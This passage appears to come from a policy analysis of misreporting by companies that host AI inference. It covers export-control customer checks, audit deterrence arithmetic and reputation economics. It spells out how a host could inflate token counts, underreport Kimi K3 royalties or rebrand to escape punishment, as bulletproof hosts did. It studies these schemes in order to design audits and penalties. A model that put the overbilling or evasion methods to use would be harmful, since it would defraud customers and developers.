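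A Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, while an American cloud company with a site nearby generally doesn't. WilmerHale stresses that the control on serving covered companies has no exception for the American site. But that site can still expand faster, and a customer that wants chips next month may not wait for the Malaysian company to get a licence.

China's government said the rule went against the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). The title refers to Jensen Huang, whose resignation followed reports that advanced chips had been entering China. Covered companies that lose access to foreign data centres may turn to Chinese chips, smugglers or data centres in the United States. The rule would serve its purpose least well if they turned to smugglers, because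 smuggled chips run in buildings that nobody has checked.

### Europe, Britain and China

No EU law appears to require a cloud company to find out who owns the customers renting its chips, or to report large training runs. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, but doesn't require the same of the company whose machines the developer used. A separate directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies and data centres to secure their own systems and report serious incidents. The closest thing to a know-your-customer rule in EU internet law applies to online marketplaces, which must verify the traders who sell through them.

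Britain similarly has security rules for cloud services but no general duty to verify who rents computing power. Both the EU and Britain forbid companies from providing economic resources to people and organisations under sanctions, so a careful host checks its customers' names against the official lists. This check is narrower than the American one, because most Chinese companies aren't on those lists. But a data centre operator in Frankfurt or London that wants more Nvidia chips will still have to ask its tenants about Chinese ownership, because its supplier is required to ask about it.

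Chinese law goes further than either in identifying users. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to get users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, messaging and online publishing. Rules from 2023 on synthetic media require services that generate text, images or sound to verify a user's identity, for instance through a phone number or company registration number, before letting the user publish anything. These laws are designed to let the authorities trace who said what online. They don't set a threshold of computing power or require a host to trace a company's foreign owners, so a Chinese host could have every chatbot user's phone number without knowing who is behind a company renting 1,000 of its GPUs.

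## When misreporting pays, and how audits and penalties change that

A data centre can keep collecting rent from a Chinese-owned tenant by hiding who owns it. Providers face similar temptations in much of what they report, because the people who know the facts usually work for the company that would profit from a false statement. How often providers lie depends partly on how much they would gain, how likely an outsider is to find out, and what they would lose if caught.

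### What a provider can misreport

| False report about | What the provider gains | Who loses | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The difference in running costs between the advertised model and a cheaper one | Customers, and the developer whose name is on the model | Customers who test the endpoint; another developer whose model is secretly answering |
| Precision | Less memory, so fewer chips for each copy | Customers whose work suffers from small errors | Someone with a reference copy and patience |
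| Tokens billed | Extra revenue at almost no cost | Customers | Customers who recount visible text; only insiders or auditors for hidden reasoning |
| Revenue owed to a developer | The unpaid royalty | The developer, and rival hosts that pay in full | An auditor who compares royalty reports with customers' invoices |
| Customers' ownership | Rent from tenants that would otherwise need a licence | Governments, and the chip supplier that relied on the answer | Banks, former staff, investigators |
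| Security | The cost of the missing controls, and contracts that require them | Anyone whose data or weights the provider holds | Staff, auditors, and intruders |
| Incidents | Customers who would have left | People whose data the intruder took | The intruder, and victims who trace the leak |

Incidents are the easiest to misreport, because the provider only has to say nothing.

Misreporting which model answered a request doesn't always save computing. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly sending its users' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as its own. Anthropic believes Moonshot used the replies to train its own software. Moonshot had not publicly addressed the allegation when the article appeared. If the allegation is true, users may have received good answers, but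 their prompts went to a company they hadn't chosen. Users who judged the service by its answers would have had little reason to complain, but Anthropic could look for the requests in its own traffic.

### Billing for tokens the model never produced

Customers pay by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Splitting tokens at random like this takes no GPU time, and a customer who sees only the text can't detect it.

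Competition strengthens the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest host charges $15 per million tokens, and a rival advertises the same model at $12 but reports 25% more tokens. Both collect the same amount for each answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper and attracts more customers.

One defence is to make the host disclose the probabilities from which the model chose each token. This makes strange ways of splitting the text into tokens easier to detect, because the model would rarely produce them. If the host also uses top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, the model cannot produce some splits at all. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the plausible-looking split with the most tokens is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

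A dishonest host doesn't need to find the longest possible split, though. The researchers wrote a program that takes the model's real answer and finds the token in it with the highest number in the model's vocabulary, which is usually a long one. The program splits that token in two, preferring pieces that also have high numbers, and repeats this a set number of times. It then runs the result through the model once to check that every token falls within the top-p limit. If so, the host bills for the longer version. Otherwise, it bills honestly.

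In a test on 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a host running a small Llama model at a temperature of 1.3 could use this scheme to overcharge by up to 11.2% when top-p was 0.99. A lower top-p excludes more tokens, so fewer false splits pass. The overcharge fell to 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. After the cost of the extra check, the scheme still raised the host's profit by more than 10.5% at a top-p of 0.99, up to 1.7% at 0.95, and up to 0.4% at 0.90.

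The 11.2% figure depends on a high top-p and a temperature above 1, settings that suit creative writing better than insurance claims. The experiment is a proof of concept and doesn't show that any provider misreports tokens. But a host that discloses no probabilities doesn't need to make its reported tokens plausible, and could in principle split every token into single characters.

Customers of an open-weight model can check their bills by recounting the tokens, because the software that splits its text into tokens is public. One mismatch means little, since models sometimes generate text with an unusual split, but a bill that runs 5% over the recount month after month needs an explanation. Customers can't recount hidden reasoning. If a model reasons for 4,000 tokens before a 300-token answer, a host that overstates the reasoning by 10% bills for 400 tokens that were never generated, which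 is more than the entire visible answer.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They prove that if an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, only prices based on the characters in each token remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. A host could convert its per-token price by multiplying it by its average number of tokens per character. At 0.25 tokens per character, $15 per million tokens becomes $3.75 per million characters. The host's profit would then vary from answer to answer, since text that needs more tokens per character costs more to generate but earns no more. Prices could still differ between characters, which might help with languages whose scripts take more tokens.

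Charging by the character is a sensible reform for visible text, but it doesn't solve the larger problem of hidden reasoning, because customers can't see that text to count its characters.

### The royalty on Kimi K3

A host that pays a developer a share of its sales also has a reason to underreport them. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to three unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. At 30%, a provider that earns $10 million from K3 owes Moonshot $3 million. If it reports only $8 million, it pays $2.4 million and keeps $600,000 that it owes. Customers still receive correct bills, so they have no reason to complain.

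Moonshot AI's public licence would be little help in recovering the money. Its five sections set no royalty rate, impose no duty to report sales and give Moonshot no right to inspect a host's books. A large host must sign a separate agreement, which would have to contain any such terms. The licence's $20 million revenue threshold therefore only starts a negotiation, and Moonshot has been asking for a 30% share in those negotiations, as 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* explains.

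The signed agreements are mostly private. Reuters reported, without giving details, that Moonshot had made similar deals with some smaller cloud companies. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT company, announced that it would share income from tokens generated by Kimi models and other income from the partnership, but didn't say in what proportion. After Bedrock added K3 in September, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported that cloud companies would pay Moonshot based on how much customers used the model. The article gives no rate and doesn't mention audits.

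Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, has published customer terms that forbid using the models or their output to build a competing product. K3's public licence has no such rule, so the rule may come from a private agreement with Moonshot, though Databricks could have added it. The customer terms don't show what Databricks must report to Moonshot. No public evidence shows that any host has agreed to let Moonshot audit its K3 sales, though some may have agreed privately.

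A host could also reduce the royalty without inventing a sales figure. It could give a customer cheap K3 tokens and make up the difference on storage, for which it owes Moonshot no royalty. It could also record K3 tokens as tokens from the successor model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro for $10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for K3, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026). At list prices and a 30% share, that would cut the royalty on each million output tokens from $4.50 to $3. A host could also report full-price input as reused input, since Bedrock lets customers save money by reusing stored parts of a prompt with K3, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. A royalty based on the number of tokens would prevent the storage trick, but would make the token count even more important.

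Moonshot can't simply check a host's figures by recounting the text, because Bedrock normally keeps customers' prompts from developers, and many customers would object if it shared theirs with a company in Beijing. But an auditor can compare the royalty report with the invoices without seeing the text. If a host overcounts usage when billing customers and undercounts it when reporting to Moonshot, an auditor who obtains both sets of figures can see the gap.

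Moonshot could also buy K3 tokens from each host through ordinary-looking accounts. If the host's royalty report listed sales by anonymous account number, Moonshot could check that its own purchases were there. With ten accounts at a host, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one missing if the host left out a fifth of its accounts at random. This would cost little and expose no customer's prompts.

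Even a good audit clause is useful only if Moonshot can enforce it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Interconnected argues that a signed contract makes it easier for the US government to intervene, because a contract is plainly a business transaction, while courts might treat a free download as an exchange of information. If the government banned transactions with Moonshot, American hosts might have to stop paying, and Moonshot would have trouble collecting what they already owed.

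### How large the loss has to be

Suppose a provider gains G each month by cheating. An auditor checks it in a given month with probability a and, if it is cheating, discovers this with probability d. The provider then loses L, which covers repayments, fines, legal costs and lost future business. Its expected loss is a × d × L, so a provider that cares only about money will stay honest if:

a × d × L > G

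A hypothetical provider gains $100,000 a month by misreporting. Each month it has a 10% chance of being audited, and an audit has an 80% chance of detecting the cheating, so the monthly chance of discovery is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. To make misreporting unprofitable on average, the provider's loss if caught must exceed $100,000 ÷ 0.08, or $1.25 million.

The figure is so much larger than the monthly gain because, to deter cheating, discovery has to cost the provider more than it would collect, on average, before being caught. With an 8% chance of detection each month, the provider would cheat for an average of 12.5 months before an auditor caught it, and would collect $1.25 million in that time.

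Repayment alone can't deter misreporting. A host that only has to return what it withheld breaks even if an auditor catches it and profits if nobody does. Licensing contracts commonly add the cost of the audit when the shortfall is large, but that may not be enough. In the K3 example, the host gains $600,000 in a year. If Moonshot audited a random quarter of its hosts each year, examined only that year's sales and had an 80% chance of finding the shortfall, a host that was caught would have to lose more than $3 million for misreporting to be unprofitable. If Moonshot audited every host, a loss above $750,000 would be enough, which is the missing $600,000 plus more than $150,000. For a large royalty, auditing every host may be easier to negotiate than making a host pay five times what it owed.

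Fining a provider a multiple of its gain can encourage small-scale cheating, even though such a fine seems fair. Suppose the fine is five times the gain, and an auditor makes 60 checks, each with a 20% chance of detecting a substituted answer. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model on 5% of requests, it has a 45% chance of being caught and an expected fine of about 2.3 times its gain. If it substitutes on only 1%, the chance falls to 11% and the expected fine to less than 0.6 times its gain, so cheating pays. A fixed minimum fine removes this incentive. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would hardly be worthwhile. That is probably true of a small host, but cheating on 1% of a very large company's traffic could be worth a lot.

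Honest providers can also fail a test, and the risk of an undeserved fine weakens their incentive to be honest. If audits wrongly accuse honest providers with probability f, an honest provider's expected loss is a × f × L, and the condition becomes a × (d − f) × L > G. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss in the illustrative case would have to exceed $1.33 million, and at that level an honest provider would face expected fines of about $6,700 a month. This is another reason to repeat a failed test before imposing a fine.

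### Where the condition fails

The condition assumes that the provider can pay the penalty. A start-up with $400,000 in assets can't pay $1.25 million, even if the contract requires it, and its owners can usually close it without paying the rest themselves. Deterring it from misreporting for the same $100,000 gain would require a monthly chance of discovery above 25%. If each audit has an 80% chance of detecting misreporting, an auditor would have to visit roughly every three months. The customer could instead hold back part of each payment or ask for a deposit. Neither works well against the anonymous operator of a shadow API, who can take the money and reopen under another name.

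Small contracts have a different problem, which is that no single customer has enough at stake to pay for an audit. If the insurer spends $5,000 a month on tokens, a 1.8% overcharge costs it $90 a month. But a host that overcharged 2,000 such customers at the same rate would collect $2.16 million a year, and an $80,000 audit on behalf of them all would cost each customer $40. The host's standard contract may also limit its liability to a year's fees. For the insurer that is $60,000, which would cover little of the damage if its patients' records were lost.

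The condition also becomes useless as the chance of detection approaches zero. If an audit had only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating in the illustrative case, the loss would have to exceed $100 million. The chance of detection is close to zero when a provider pads its count of hidden reasoning tokens, unless it has committed to its records in advance, and when a local shareholder secretly acts for someone else. In such cases, demanding ever larger penalties is pointless, and it is better to make the provider keep evidence that an auditor can check or to stop basing payment on something only the provider can see.

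### Auditors who need the provider's business

An audit also deters nobody if the auditor prefers not to find anything. The provider usually chooses and pays the firm that writes its SOC 2 report or grants its ISO certificate, so a strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one. The customers who would benefit from a strict audit neither pay for it nor choose the auditor. Still, most auditors have a reputation and a professional licence to protect, so this conflict doesn't make every report worthless.

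Companies sometimes make false statements about their security. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor. The company had reported a score of 104 for its security controls to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told it that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met an adequate security standard. MORSECORP had scored itself, so the case shows the weakness of self-assessment, not corruption by an auditor.

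TechCrunch reported in March 2026 that an anonymous writer had accused Delve, a start-up that automates the preparation of security audits, of giving customers fabricated evidence and relying on audit firms that approved reports with little scrutiny. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issued the final reports. The anonymous accusation doesn't establish that the reports were false, but it gives buyers a reason to ask who collected the evidence for a SOC 2 report and which tests the auditor performed personally.

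### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that paying auditors differently makes them more honest comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as hosts do.

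The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. Under those rules, factories were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements. Soon after the audits, engineers from independent technical colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

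Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where someone inventing a number would be likely to put it.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the factories that had polluted the most.

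The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A host that copied only the random assignment might benefit much less. Gujarat's regulator could also punish or close a factory, and the factories probably wouldn't have cut their pollution if it lacked that power. No regulator has comparable power over whether a host serves the right model.

Back-checks suit some hosting audits better than others. A second tester can send new prompts to an endpoint or recount a sample of bills, and should get roughly the same result as the first. However, a host can change its model within minutes, whereas a factory without a filter can't quickly hide that. Two honest security auditors may also disagree about whether a company manages staff access well. Gujarat's design would therefore be easiest to apply to royalties, token bills and model tests. A security audit would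 need a narrower question, such as whether former employees' accounts still work.

### Asking the chip seller to check its buyer

The November 2026 export rule gives a similar job to chip sellers, whose conflict of interest is even more direct than an auditor's. An auditor who reports a problem may lose next year's fee, while a seller that finds a buyer's hidden Chinese owner may lose the sale it is about to make. The salesperson may also lose a commission, and the buyer can try another supplier.

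US export law makes up for some of this with heavy penalties. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a seller would make a gross profit of $30 million on a $50 million order it knows is illegal. The fine could be at most $100 million, so it alone would deter the seller only if the chance of having to pay it were above 30%. To impose it, BIS would have to find out who really used the chips and show that the seller knew or should have known. Criminal charges or a ban on exporting would hurt the seller far more, so they could deter it even if discovery were much less likely.

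The rule's presumption of knowledge deals with sellers who avoid asking. It does less about a seller who asks, gets a neat but false answer and doesn't want to check it. The seller does have some advantages as an inspector, because it understands the hardware and can refuse to supply more chips, which matters greatly to a growing data centre.

An independent auditor, used to examine tenants while protecting their privacy, could also reduce this conflict, provided BIS chose the auditor and paid it from a charge on licence applications. The seller would still decide whether to ship. BIS would have to find enough auditors who could trace foreign owners, and data centres in countries that resent the rule might not let the auditors in.

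### Comparing the remedies

Assigning auditors at random removes their reason to please the provider, because a lenient report can't win them the next contract. Moonshot could assign the auditors for Kimi hosts, but it sells the same model and would be choosing inspectors for its competitors. A body that developers and hosts controlled jointly would be more credible. Random assignment would achieve less if only three firms could do the work, because a provider would soon know all three.

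**Pooled fees** solve the problem of small contracts and stop a provider from threatening to withhold payment. Suppose an audit costs $80,000 and the pool covers the 26 services that were selling K3 in early October. Randomly auditing five of them a year would cost $400,000, or about $15,400 per service, and give each a 19% chance of being audited. If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting misreporting, a host hiding $600,000 in royalties would be deterred only if it stood to lose about $3.9 million when caught, so the pool would need either more audits or a substantial penalty. Flat contributions would fall hardest on the smallest hosts, while contributions based on sales would bring back the incentive to underreport sales.

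**Back-checks**, in which a second team repeats some audits, apply the deterrence condition to the auditor. Suppose a clean report is worth $50,000 to an audit firm in future fees. If the second team repeats one audit in five and has an 80% chance of exposing a false report, the firm must expect exposure to cost it more than $312,500 to be deterred. Losing its place on the approved list could easily cost that much. Back-checks are the remedy to add first where a measurement is easy to repeat, since they also catch honest incompetence. But they will miss an error if both teams use the same faulty test.

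**Whistleblower rewards** are most useful when misreporting is hard to detect from outside. A scheme to pad hidden token counts needs engineers to build it, and some of them may come to dislike it. If ten people knew, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did. The former employee who reported MORSECORP received $851,000 under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government and normally gives the whistleblower 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An employee of a host that cheats only private customers can't rely on that law, so a developer would have to write a reward into its contract with the host and give the host's staff a safe way to claim it. Rewards also attract mistaken and malicious accusations, so somebody has to investigate each one before acting on it.

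**Liability** would make an auditor pay customers who relied on a careless report. A typical SOC 2 auditor works for the provider under a contract that limits what the auditor owes anyone else. A customer could ask for a letter entitling it to rely on the report, but small customers will rarely get one. Heavier liability would probably raise prices and make auditors avoid young companies with untidy records, some of which are honest. It would also have no effect on an audit firm with no assets, unless the firm had to carry insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to check how the firm does its audits.

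## What reputation deters and what it does not

Customers can punish a dishonest host by taking their business elsewhere, without a regulator, an auditor or a court. The lost business can cost the host more than any penalty in its contracts. But customers have to hear about the misconduct, trace it to the right company and care about it. They are much more likely to care about getting bad answers than about another customer of the same host attacking a hospital.

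### Who keeps the record

Moonshot AI plans to rank Kimi's hosts publicly and expects the publicity to make them put accuracy first. Its own reputation is also at risk, because users who get poor answers can't easily tell whether the model is weak or the host is running it badly. When Moonshot released its tests, it published results only for its own service. All six tests measure output quality, so a host could rank first even if it served a ransomware gang.

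Kimi K3's licence also refers to "certified inference partners", whose customers are exempt from two requirements. Otherwise, a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or earns more than $20 million a month, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently, and large sellers of model access must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Certification should therefore attract large customers, and a host would lose some of them if Moonshot withdrew it. A buyer should ask what the host had to do to qualify.

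Moonshot earns money from some of the hosts it would judge. If it takes 30% of their K3 sales, expelling a host with $10 million in sales would put $3 million at risk. But if that host's customers moved to Moonshot's own service, Moonshot would collect the whole $10 million, less the cost of running the model. It could therefore be too lenient with a valuable partner or too harsh with a rival.

A router can act on a host's record faster than any customer, because it chooses a host for every request. In October 2025 OpenRouter introduced Exacto, an option that sends requests only to hosts with better results on tool calls. A host left out of Exacto loses traffic without any public accusation. OpenRouter has made its money from a fee on the credit customers buy, so it would earn slightly more if a host overcharged them by padding its token counts. But a router with many hosts loses little by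 dropping one. Willison (2026) noted that when K3 came out, most of the seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter charged the same price for input. Customers could therefore switch among those hosts without paying more for input.

Reports of misuse tend to circulate privately. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This may help one member recognise an attacker that another has already encountered. But the members fund the forum, so it has little reason to rank them publicly.

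### When future business keeps a host honest

Suppose a host earns a profit of π each month and could gain an extra g this month by cheating. Customers find out with probability p, and if they do, the business ends. The host values a dollar of next month's profit at δ dollars today. This discount factor is less than 1 because of interest and because the business might fail for other reasons.

An honest host's profits are worth π + δπ + δ²π and so on, which adds up to π/(1 − δ). Everything after this month is worth δπ/(1 − δ), and a host that cheats has a probability p of losing it. Honesty therefore pays if:

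g ≤ πδp/(1 − δ)

The limit is the same for a host that plans to cheat every month, because it faces the same choice each time.

With a monthly profit of $100,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, the host's future business is worth $1.9 million. If customers have a 10% chance of noticing cheating, the host stays honest as long as cheating would gain no more than $190,000 a month. If the chance is 1%, the limit falls to $19,000. The chance of being noticed is probably around 10% for a provider that swaps in a much smaller model, and may be below 1% for one that inflates its count of hidden reasoning tokens.

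The discount factor also makes a large difference. At 0.95, a reasonable figure for a young company in an uncertain market, a profit due in a year counts for only 54% of its face value. A well-established host with a factor of 0.99 would resist gains of up to $990,000 at the same 10% chance of detection. A shadow API that expects to close soon might have a factor of 0.5 and would resist gains of only up to $10,000.

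In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Klein and Leffler examined how far reputation can replace the courts. They assumed that every customer learns of any cheating by the next purchase and that the firm then loses all future sales of anything customers can't inspect beforehand. Even so, they found that firms would always cheat if competition had pushed prices down to the cost of production, because honest future sales would bring in no profit. Customers have to pay somewhat more than that cost so that a firm that cheats loses future profit.

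The argument is a problem for buyers of open-weight inference, who like having dozens of hosts compete on price, because a host with almost no margin has almost no reason to protect its reputation. Also, only the part of π that the host couldn't earn some other way matters. If a disgraced host could rent out its GPUs for a profit of $80,000 a month, it would be risking only $20,000 a month, and its limit would fall from $190,000 to $38,000.

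Klein and Leffler suggest that customers look for money the firm has already spent and couldn't recover if it lost its reputation, such as advertising. For a host, this could include software written for its own service. A high price alone is poor evidence of honesty. One of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues tested charged OpenAI's full price for what looked like a small free model. High prices keep a seller honest only if customers eventually notice cheating and know whom to blame, and neither was likely in that case.

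Customers may also blame the wrong company. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm supplied a product, one firm's bad work hurts the whole industry. Someone who uses K3 through a router and never checks which host answered is in that position, although the router discloses it.

### Coming back under another name

Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a firm caught cheating can't return to the same industry under a new name. A host often can, since it needs only a new company, a new website and the same GPUs. If it is out of business for m months and then earns as much as before, it loses δπ(1 − δ^m)/(1 − δ) instead of all its future profit. The table applies this to the host with a $100,000 monthly profit and a discount factor of 0.95.

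| What happens after detection | Chance of detection | Largest monthly gain the host would forgo |
|---|---|---|
| The business ends | 10% | $190,000 |
| The business ends | 1% | $19,000 |
| Only 30% of customers leave, for good | 10% | $57,000 |
| The host returns after three months | 10% | $27,100 |
| The host returns the next day | 10% | About $300 |

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which strangers meet in pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name but not the person behind it. If names are permanent, people can punish those who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If people can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer.

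The market can still function if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have a record, because the prospect of starting again discourages cheating. Honest newcomers are treated just as poorly, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a tenth of the participants leave each round, the market loses about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation by treating newcomers this way.

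A buyer can make a new host earn trust by starting with a small contract and paying after delivery. This is sensible, but it gives established hosts an advantage they may not deserve.

An entry fee would replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich participants can exclude poor ones. A $50,000 registration fee would barely affect a large cloud company but might prevent a start-up from opening. A deposit is fairer because an honest host gets it back. If a host could return immediately under a new name, it would take a deposit of about $1.05 million to deter it from cheating for a gain of $100,000 with a 10% chance of detection. With a 1% chance, the deposit would have to be ten times as large. Somebody trustworthy also has to decide when the host forfeits it.

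Verifying identity costs less. If a buyer can link a new company to the people who ran the old one, the loss from being caught rises back towards the full $1.9 million. Friedman and Resnick worry that banning anonymity would harm people who need it, such as members of online support groups for AIDS. A business that asks for other people's medical records and source code has a much weaker claim to anonymity. The identity check has to cover directors and controlling owners, since the company's name is the easiest thing to change. It should also record why the earlier company closed, because most failed businesses weren't dishonest.

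### Harm that costs the customer nothing

All this assumes that customers leave when they learn what a host has done. They have a reason to leave if the host has served them a worse model. But if it has let another customer write ransomware, an insurer that uses the host to summarize claims still gets summaries as good as before, and moving to another host would take time and money. Some customers would leave on principle or to protect their own reputation. Others might arrive because the host doesn't check how customers use its models.

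Suppose that when a host becomes known as lax, the customers who leave take monthly profits of ℓ with them and the new ones bring in s. If g is now what the host saves by not screening, careful screening pays only if:

g ≤ δp(ℓ − s)/(1 − δ)

If departing customers cost the host $5,000 a month and new ones bring in $8,000, the right-hand side is negative. The host would then earn more by staying lax even if screening cost nothing, and its earnings would rise as more people learned that it was lax. A higher chance of detection, which keeps a host honest about quality, would make the problem worse here.

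### What happened in web hosting

Companies that host websites have faced the same incentives for decades. Some, known as bulletproof hosts, knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and the police.

Virtualine was one of the most successful bulletproof hosting providers until October 2026, when the FBI seized its main domain. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* that it had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments researchers tracked to such hosts that year. Virtualine advertised its bad record, boasting on a hacker forum in 2025 that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". From March 2026 it also sold a protection plan, which promised that if the police made an official request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the server to an unconnected shell company and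 switch it back on.

Virtualine claimed to ban child abuse material and terrorism. US prosecutors allege that it kept a forum trading in child abuse images online after police in three countries had warned it, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Virtualine disputes the allegations. If they are true, it broke the one promise it had made for the benefit of outsiders, and its paying customers had no reason to object.

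Changing names was part of the business. Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine said in an open letter that it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day. Aeza Group, another bulletproof host, had already done something similar. The US Treasury sanctioned it in July 2025, and in November the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company they called a front for Aeza. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* adds that the new sanctions also covered Aeza's new director and two more front companies, in Serbia and Uzbekistan. Sanctioning people was sensible, since they are harder to replace than companies.

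Sanctions and seizures may hurt a hosting company more by making its customers distrust it than by damaging its public reputation. Dutch police seized dozens of Virtualine's servers and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Criminals had paid Virtualine for anonymity, so the seizure gave them a reason to doubt the quality of its service, the only part of its reputation they cared about.

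Suppliers punish a record of abuse more readily than customers do. First VPN, which hid the origin of its customers' internet traffic, advertised on criminal forums for years, and abuse complaints didn't drive its customers away. But the complaints did make it harder to rent servers. Its operator used false names because the servers' owners might have refused him over the complaints, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

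*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the seized records of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that the police had shut down. MaxiDed's servers came from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, and its profit margins were so thin that a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Stricter checks by suppliers could raise costs by that much, although hundreds of suppliers are hard to coordinate.

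Public rankings seem to work better on careless organisations. *How would information disclosure influence organizations' outbound spam volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment with 7,919 American organisations. The researchers sent organisations reports comparing their outgoing spam with that of similar organisations, and published some of the results. Reports combined with publicity reduced spam among the organisations that had been sending the most. Most of these organisations weren't web hosts, and presumably few of them wanted to send spam. A similar ranking would have helped Virtualine attract customers.

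### Pressure from suppliers

In November 2025, nine government agencies from six countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published advice to internet service providers on dealing with bulletproof hosts. *Bulletproof Defense* (CISA, 2025) proposes that these providers, which connect hosts to the rest of the internet, agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts with one another. They would block a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, then ask for confirmation that the abusive customers had gone. If nothing had changed, they would block the addresses again.

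The guide also recommends checking new customers' identities and bank details. It suggests making applicants send a code from their email address or phone, because bulletproof hosts often use accounts that can receive messages but not send them.

An AI host depends on suppliers too. A developer can refuse to give it closed weights, a router can stop sending it requests, and a data centre can decline to renew its lease. At the earlier figures, a three-month suspension of all its business would cost a host about $271,000. If a router accounted for a quarter of that business, a suspension by that router alone would cost about $68,000. The losses from repeated suspensions would add up, and a host that had made an honest mistake could end the suspensions by fixing it.

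These suppliers also earn money from the host, so they need a reason to act against it. Internet service providers have a reason because abuse can get their own IP addresses blocked. The AI companies' best reason may be fear of regulators, and that fear is much weaker where no regulator is paying attention.

A bulletproof host can evade a block by getting a new network number in two to five business days and moving its old addresses to it. Blocking can also harm innocent customers. CISA warns that criminals often rent only a small part of a legitimate network, so blocking the whole network cuts off everyone else on it. A router that dropped an entire AI host over one abusive customer would likewise harm the host's other customers, so it should first ask the host to remove the abusive one.

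### A record of misuse

Outsiders can compile lists of abusive web hosts because abuse can be traced to the host. A phishing page, for example, has an address on its host's network. Spamhaus, which publishes free lists of addresses linked to spam and malware, can collect this evidence without asking the host. Malicious code written by an AI model doesn't show where the model ran. The police may find the code on a victim's computer without ever learning which host ran the model, so a record of misuse at AI hosts would depend heavily on what the hosts report.

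Publishing the raw number of abusive accounts each host reports would be a mistake. If two hosts each have 1,000 abusive accounts, and the careful one finds and reports 800 while the careless one finds and reports 50, the careful host would look 16 times worse.

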